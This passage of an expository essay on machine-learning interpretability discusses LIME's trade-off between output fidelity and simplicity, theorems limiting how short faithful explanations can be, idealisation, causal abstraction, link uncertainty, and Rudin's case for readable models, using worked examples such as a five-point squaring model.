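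Interpolation most directly affects the length of an interpretation. A model that blends stored cases contains those cases, so a complete account has to list them or find a pattern in them. Interpolation affects the account's vocabulary only indirectly, because the features that make one case count as near another could be patterns we have no name for or something as familiar as spiky edges. It also makes the model's mechanism differ from the world's. Planets don't move by averaging past orbits, so a perfect account of a model that predicts their positions this way wouldn't explain why they move as they do. But the same is true of a network that fits ellipses, which needn't interpolate between cases at all.

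An interpretation doesn't have to lose relevance as it gains accuracy. Whether it does depends on what the user wants to know and which of the three obstacles applies.

### What LIME trades off

LIME, which fits a simple formula to a model's outputs around a single case, balances accuracy against simplicity explicitly. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, define its explanation of a case $x$ as

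$$\xi(x) = \arg\min_{g \in G}\; \mathcal L(f, g, \pi_x) + \Omega(g).$$

Here $f$ is the model and $g$ is a candidate explanation from a family $G$ of simple models. $\mathcal L$ measures how badly $g$ reproduces the model's outputs, and $\pi_x$ gives more weight to inputs that resemble $x$. $\Omega$ measures the complexity of $g$, such as the depth of a decision tree or the number of words in a formula. To explain how a classifier sorted a message, LIME deletes random words from it, records how the output changes, and fits a formula that uses at most a fixed number of words.

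Each level of complexity has a smallest achievable error, and together these make up a frontier. A few accounts of the five-point model give a rough idea of its shape, if we measure the error over the whole range from 0 to 4:

| Account of the model | Largest error |
|---|---|
| "It gives about 8" | 8 |
| "It multiplies by 4 and subtracts 2" | 2 |
| "It squares the input" | 0.25 |
| The five cases, joined by straight lines | 0 |

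The account becomes both more accurate and more useful down to the third row. Only the last step might disappoint someone who wanted a quick rule.

The frontier is between output fidelity and simplicity, not between faithfulness and relevancy, because LIME measures neither of the latter. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) points out that LIME gives the same explanation for two models that behave identically but have different internal structures. Ribeiro and colleagues describe $\Omega$ as a measure of complexity "as opposed to interpretability". They expect machine-learning practitioners to understand small Bayesian networks that would confuse other people.

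One of their examples shows that the same explanation can be relevant to one person and not to another. A classifier distinguished messages about Christianity from messages about atheism with 94% accuracy on held-out data. LIME showed that it was relying on words like "Posting", "Host" and "Re". "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. This explanation would matter to an engineer deciding whether to use the classifier elsewhere, but not to someone hoping to learn about religion.

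A longer explanation doesn't help if it is in the wrong terms. LIME usually explains an image classifier by listing the patches of the image that mattered. If a classifier labels sepia photographs "retro", no list of patches, however long, can convey this, but the word "sepia" would. The terms people can use also change. Thompson, in *Forms of explanation and understanding for neuroscience and artificial intelligence*, notes that whether scientists find an explanation intelligible depends on their skills and the state of their field, but whether it is true doesn't. Someone who learns how exponents turn multiplication into addition can then use the account of the multiplying network, which is no less accurate than before.

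### The squaring rule with more data

In the parabola example, the squaring rule's largest error within the range of the data depends only on the spacing of the training points. Suppose that neighbouring points are a distance $h$ apart. For an input $x$ between the points $a$ and $a+h$, the join-the-dots model exceeds the true square by

$$f(x) - x^2 = (x-a)(a+h-x) \le \frac{h^2}{4}.$$

The two factors add up to $h$, so their product is largest when they are equal. Both equal $h/2$ halfway between the training points.

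| Distance between training points | Largest error of "it squares the input", from 0 to 4 | Stored cases | Error of the same rule at 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 5 | 6 |
| 0.1 | 0.0025 | 41 | 4.2 |
| 0.01 | 0.000025 | 401 | 4.02 |

More data can make a simple, relevant rule a more accurate description of a network's behavior, even though the rule still misdescribes how the network produces that behavior.

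A forecaster who wants to know roughly what the model will output at 2.5 needs only the squaring rule and the range in which it holds. An auditor investigating a suspicious output needs the mechanism, because the squaring rule doesn't show which stored cases to check. A safety engineer worried about an input of 6 needs one short fact about the mechanism, that the model continues its last straight line beyond the training data.

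None of the three needs the list of 401 cases. The auditor and the engineer need a faithful account of only the part of the mechanism that bears on their question. In a network with thousands of inputs, the auditor's account could still be very long.

### Proofs that a short account must be wrong somewhere

Recent theorems limit how short a fully accurate explanation can be. Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, measures a model by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that reproduces its outputs. Rao proved that any explanation with a lower complexity than the model must disagree with it on some input. If the explanation agreed with the model on every input, the two would be the same function and so have the same complexity.

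This doesn't establish how large the disagreements are or how often they occur. Rao also proved that, for functions whose outputs change at a limited rate, the complexity of an explanation with a given error can grow exponentially with the number of inputs. For example, a table that covers every combination of ten values for each input needs 100 entries for two inputs and 10 billion for ten. But an explanation that has to be accurate only near one case can be much simpler.

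Interpolation doesn't by itself make a model complex in this sense. The model with 401 stored cases has a very short program, because the program can calculate the stored answers as squares instead of listing them. If the answers were irregular measurements, the program would have to list them.

Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, also take the model's performance into account. They proved that a complex environment, good performance, an interpretable explanation and complete faithfulness can't all occur together. Earlier results of this kind, such as one by Bilodeau and colleagues, covered only particular types of explanation, like scores for each input. Leaving out small terms, the new inequality is

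$$S + |e| \ge \mathbb{E}\,[\,C(Y \mid X)\,].$$

$S$ is the model's average logarithmic perplexity, which is high when the model gives the right answers low probabilities. $|e|$ is the length of a completely faithful explanation, and $C(Y \mid X)$ is the length of the shortest program that produces the right answer $Y$ from the input $X$. If the right answers take 10,000 bits on average and the model's perplexity accounts for 2,000 of them, a completely faithful explanation needs at least about 8,000 bits. Suzuki and Wang assume only that an interpretable explanation must be short, and don't try to define interpretability.

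The inequality matters most for models that produce long texts or images. A yes-or-no diagnosis takes one bit to write down, so the right-hand side is tiny and the inequality doesn't rule out a one-line explanation. It would rule one out only if we treated many patients' diagnoses as a single long answer.

Both theorems are about outputs. Suzuki and Wang count an explanation as completely faithful if a program can use it to calculate the model's output probabilities to any desired precision, whatever happens inside the model. Neither proof assumes that networks interpolate, so the same limits apply to a network that follows thousands of rules. The theorems support Elton's point about length, but they don't show whether anyone needs the parts that a short explanation omits. Suzuki and Wang recommend explaining only the behaviour that matters for a given application.

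### When a false account is good enough

Some critics think that an explanation which is wrong somewhere isn't an explanation at all. A tool like LIME calculates something different from the network and sometimes disagrees with it, so in their view it provides only a rationalisation. Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, replies that scientists learn from false models all the time. One of them is the ideal gas law,

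$$PV = nRT,$$

which relates the pressure $P$ and volume $V$ of a gas to its amount $n$ and temperature $T$, with $R$ a constant. The law treats molecules as if they took up almost no space and didn't attract each other, which isn't true of any real gas. The van der Waals equation has extra terms that correct for this, and it is more accurate. But students who learn the simpler law still come to understand something about gases.

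Philosophers call such deliberate falsehoods idealisations. According to Fleisher, they help in three ways. They make a model simple enough to grasp. They can also show what makes little difference, as when the ideal gas law sets the attraction between molecules to zero. And they can leave out things that do make a difference, so that people can concentrate on something else. For example, one model of why vampire bats share food with hungry neighbours assumes an infinite population that reproduces asexually. Both assumptions are false, but they make it easier to see how sharing benefits the bats in the long run.

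Fleisher finds the same benefits in LIME. Its formulas are short, and it greys out the parts of a photograph that hardly affected the result. It also leaves out what would happen if an input changed drastically, which suits a loan applicant who could raise her income a little but couldn't transform her finances.

"It squares the input" is a good idealisation for the forecaster, who can ignore an error of at most $h^2/4$. But the analyst's income rule for the bank's model is a mistake if the customer wants to know why the bank refused her. Fleisher accepts that a person who is owed reasons must get the true ones. So an idealisation may distort a great deal, as long as it doesn't distort what its user is asking about.

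Current tools also fall a little short of the comparison with physics. Physicists know when the ideal gas law breaks down. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest estimating LIME's error on inputs near the case in question, but the user still doesn't know how far from that case the formula stops working. Fleisher concedes that different methods often pick out different features as most important, so successful uses may be fairly rare at present.

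### Faithful at a higher level

A short account of a network can be completely accurate if it describes the network at a higher level. Suppose someone thinks that a network adds three numbers by adding the first two and then adding the third. To test this, she runs the network on 1, 2 and 3, but replaces the activity of the neurons that supposedly hold the first sum with their activity from a run on 4, 5 and 6. If she is right, the network should now output 9 + 3 = 12, regardless of how the neurons encode the 9.

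Geiger and colleagues generalise this test in their theory of causal abstraction. A simple algorithm $\mathcal H$ is an abstraction of a network $\mathcal L$ if, for every change $i$ in an agreed set,

$$\tau(\text{Solve}(\mathcal L_i)) = \text{Solve}(\mathcal H_{\omega(i)}).$$

$\text{Solve}$ gives the state that results from running the network or the algorithm. The function $\tau$ translates the network's state into the algorithm's terms, and $\omega$ translates a change to the network into the matching change to the algorithm. Changing the network and then translating the resulting state must give the same state as making the matching change to the algorithm. Each quantity in the algorithm must also correspond to a separate part of the network.

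An algorithm that meets this condition can leave out nearly everything about the network without being wrong about it. For the five-point model, the description "it blends the answers of the two neighbouring cases, giving the nearer one more weight" meets the condition. If we change the stored answer for 3 from 9 to 10, the description correctly predicts that the output at 2.5 will rise to 7. The squaring rule fails because it does not include the stored answers.

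This is the most direct reply to Elton, because it distinguishes leaving out detail from being inaccurate. It also fits Elton's definition of a mechanistic explanation, which only has to describe a model's operations approximately. In practice, an exact match is too much to expect from a large model. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes interpretability research on such models as a search for *approximate* causal abstractions. Geiger and colleagues let researchers choose which changes to test and how to score approximate matches. They suggest that safety might require a perfectly faithful account for some kinds of input and a looser one for others.

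However, the condition is only as meaningful as the translation. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that, under assumptions they consider reasonable, an arbitrarily complicated translation can match any network to any algorithm. Most researchers use linear translations, which rules this out, but the theory doesn't require them to. Without some such limit, all the complexity can move from the explanation into the translation, and a one-line algorithm that needs a million-parameter translation isn't a short account of a network.

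### Evidence about the world

Scientists who use a network to understand a phenomenon may need more evidence connecting the two, rather than a better account of the network. Sullivan argues in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* that *link uncertainty*, a lack of such evidence, is the main limit on their understanding.

Sullivan begins with Thomas Schelling's simulation of a city, which places two kinds of coins on a checkerboard. A coin moves if more than 70% of its neighbours are of the other kind, and the board ends up segregated. Schelling had shown that fairly mild preferences *could* segregate a city. To find out whether they do, researchers had to study real people's preferences. More detail about the simulation's program, or about the path of a particular coin, wouldn't have helped.

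Sullivan then compares three networks that are about equally opaque. One recognises melanoma in photographs, and doctors already have extensive evidence that the appearance of a mole indicates cancer. Another predicts diseases from medical records, but it seems to rely partly on doctors' decisions to order tests. The third, given five photographs of each person, could tell which of two men was gay 91% of the time. Its developers took this as support for a theory about prenatal hormones, although many of the features it tracked came from grooming or how people take pictures for dating sites. Sullivan concludes that the melanoma network can help doctors understand skin cancer, but the third network can't explain sexual orientation.

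If Sullivan is right, a scientist can learn from a network without a detailed account of its mechanism. But no one can object that a network relies on grooming until a sufficiently faithful interpretation reveals it. Sullivan accepts that scientists need some high-level knowledge of a model, and thinks saliency maps and similar tests can supply it. This is optimistic, because Adebayo and colleagues found that some popular maps hardly depend on the network. A faithful interpretation still helps scientists choose which links to test.

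In *Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty*, Jensen (2026) thinks Sullivan has misidentified the problem. Networks do find real dependencies in the data, but scientists don't know which causal mechanisms produce them, which Jensen calls "mechanism uncertainty". The orbit network that fits ellipses is an example. On both views, scientists need more evidence about the world, which a longer description of the network can't provide.

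### Using readable models instead

Rudin would avoid this problem by using models that people can read, at least for high-stakes decisions. Sullivan (2024) reports in *SIDEs* that Rudin thinks explanations of black-box models "must be wrong". If a readable explanation were right about every case, it could replace the original model. A readable model is its own explanation, so its output fidelity and mechanistic faithfulness are both perfect. Rudin also argues that readable models are about as accurate as networks for many purposes.

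Elton agrees that nobody has rigorously established a general trade-off between readability and predictive accuracy, but sees a lot of evidence for one. Deep neural networks perform best in many fields. Even heavily compressed models need at least 100,000 parameters to do well on ImageNet, and attempts to turn image or language networks into simple models of equal accuracy typically fail. Elton adds that parts of the human brain may be just as hard to interpret. We trust other people anyway, partly because they can explain their decisions in terms we understand.

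Rudin's advice is easiest to follow for records like those in the stroke example, where seven if-then statements made a usable model. Elton's answer is strongest for scans and text. But even a completely readable model may not be relevant to its readers. People who saw the apartment model's eight weights were worse at predicting its prices than people who saw no formula.

The choice of model matters because equally accurate models can work in different ways. The statistician Leo Breiman called this the Rashomon effect. The five-point model, for example, has a rival that stores no training cases:

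$$f(x) = x + 2\,\text{ReLU}(x-1) + 2\,\text{ReLU}(x-2) + 2\,\text{ReLU}(x-3).$$

For every input of 0 or more, this formula gives exactly the same output as joining the dots, but deleting a part affects the two models differently. Deleting the stored case for 1 changes the output only for inputs between 0 and 2, while deleting the formula's $\text{ReLU}(x-1)$ term changes the output for every input above 1, and lowers the one at 4 from 16 to 10.

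Elton cites the example of networks that detect Alzheimer's disease in brain scans. Heat maps differed significantly between networks trained on different parts of the data, although the networks were equally accurate. The maps differed even when only the random starting weights changed. Some of this variation may come from the heat maps rather than the networks.

The Rashomon effect, in which many models predict equally well, gives some support to both sides. One of those models may be readable, which helps Rudin's argument. Elton concludes from the same effect that only mechanistic explanations can settle questions about robustness, because models with the same test score can have different weaknesses.

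It also creates a conflict between accuracy and relevance for a doctor who wants to learn about Alzheimer's. A more complete account of one network includes more details that would have differed in another training run. This would be true whether or not the networks interpolate. Murdoch and colleagues advise against interpreting any part of a model that changes after a small, reasonable change to the data or the model. A researcher who follows this advice would tell the doctor only what the networks have in common. The differences would still matter to an engineer choosing one of the networks for a hospital.
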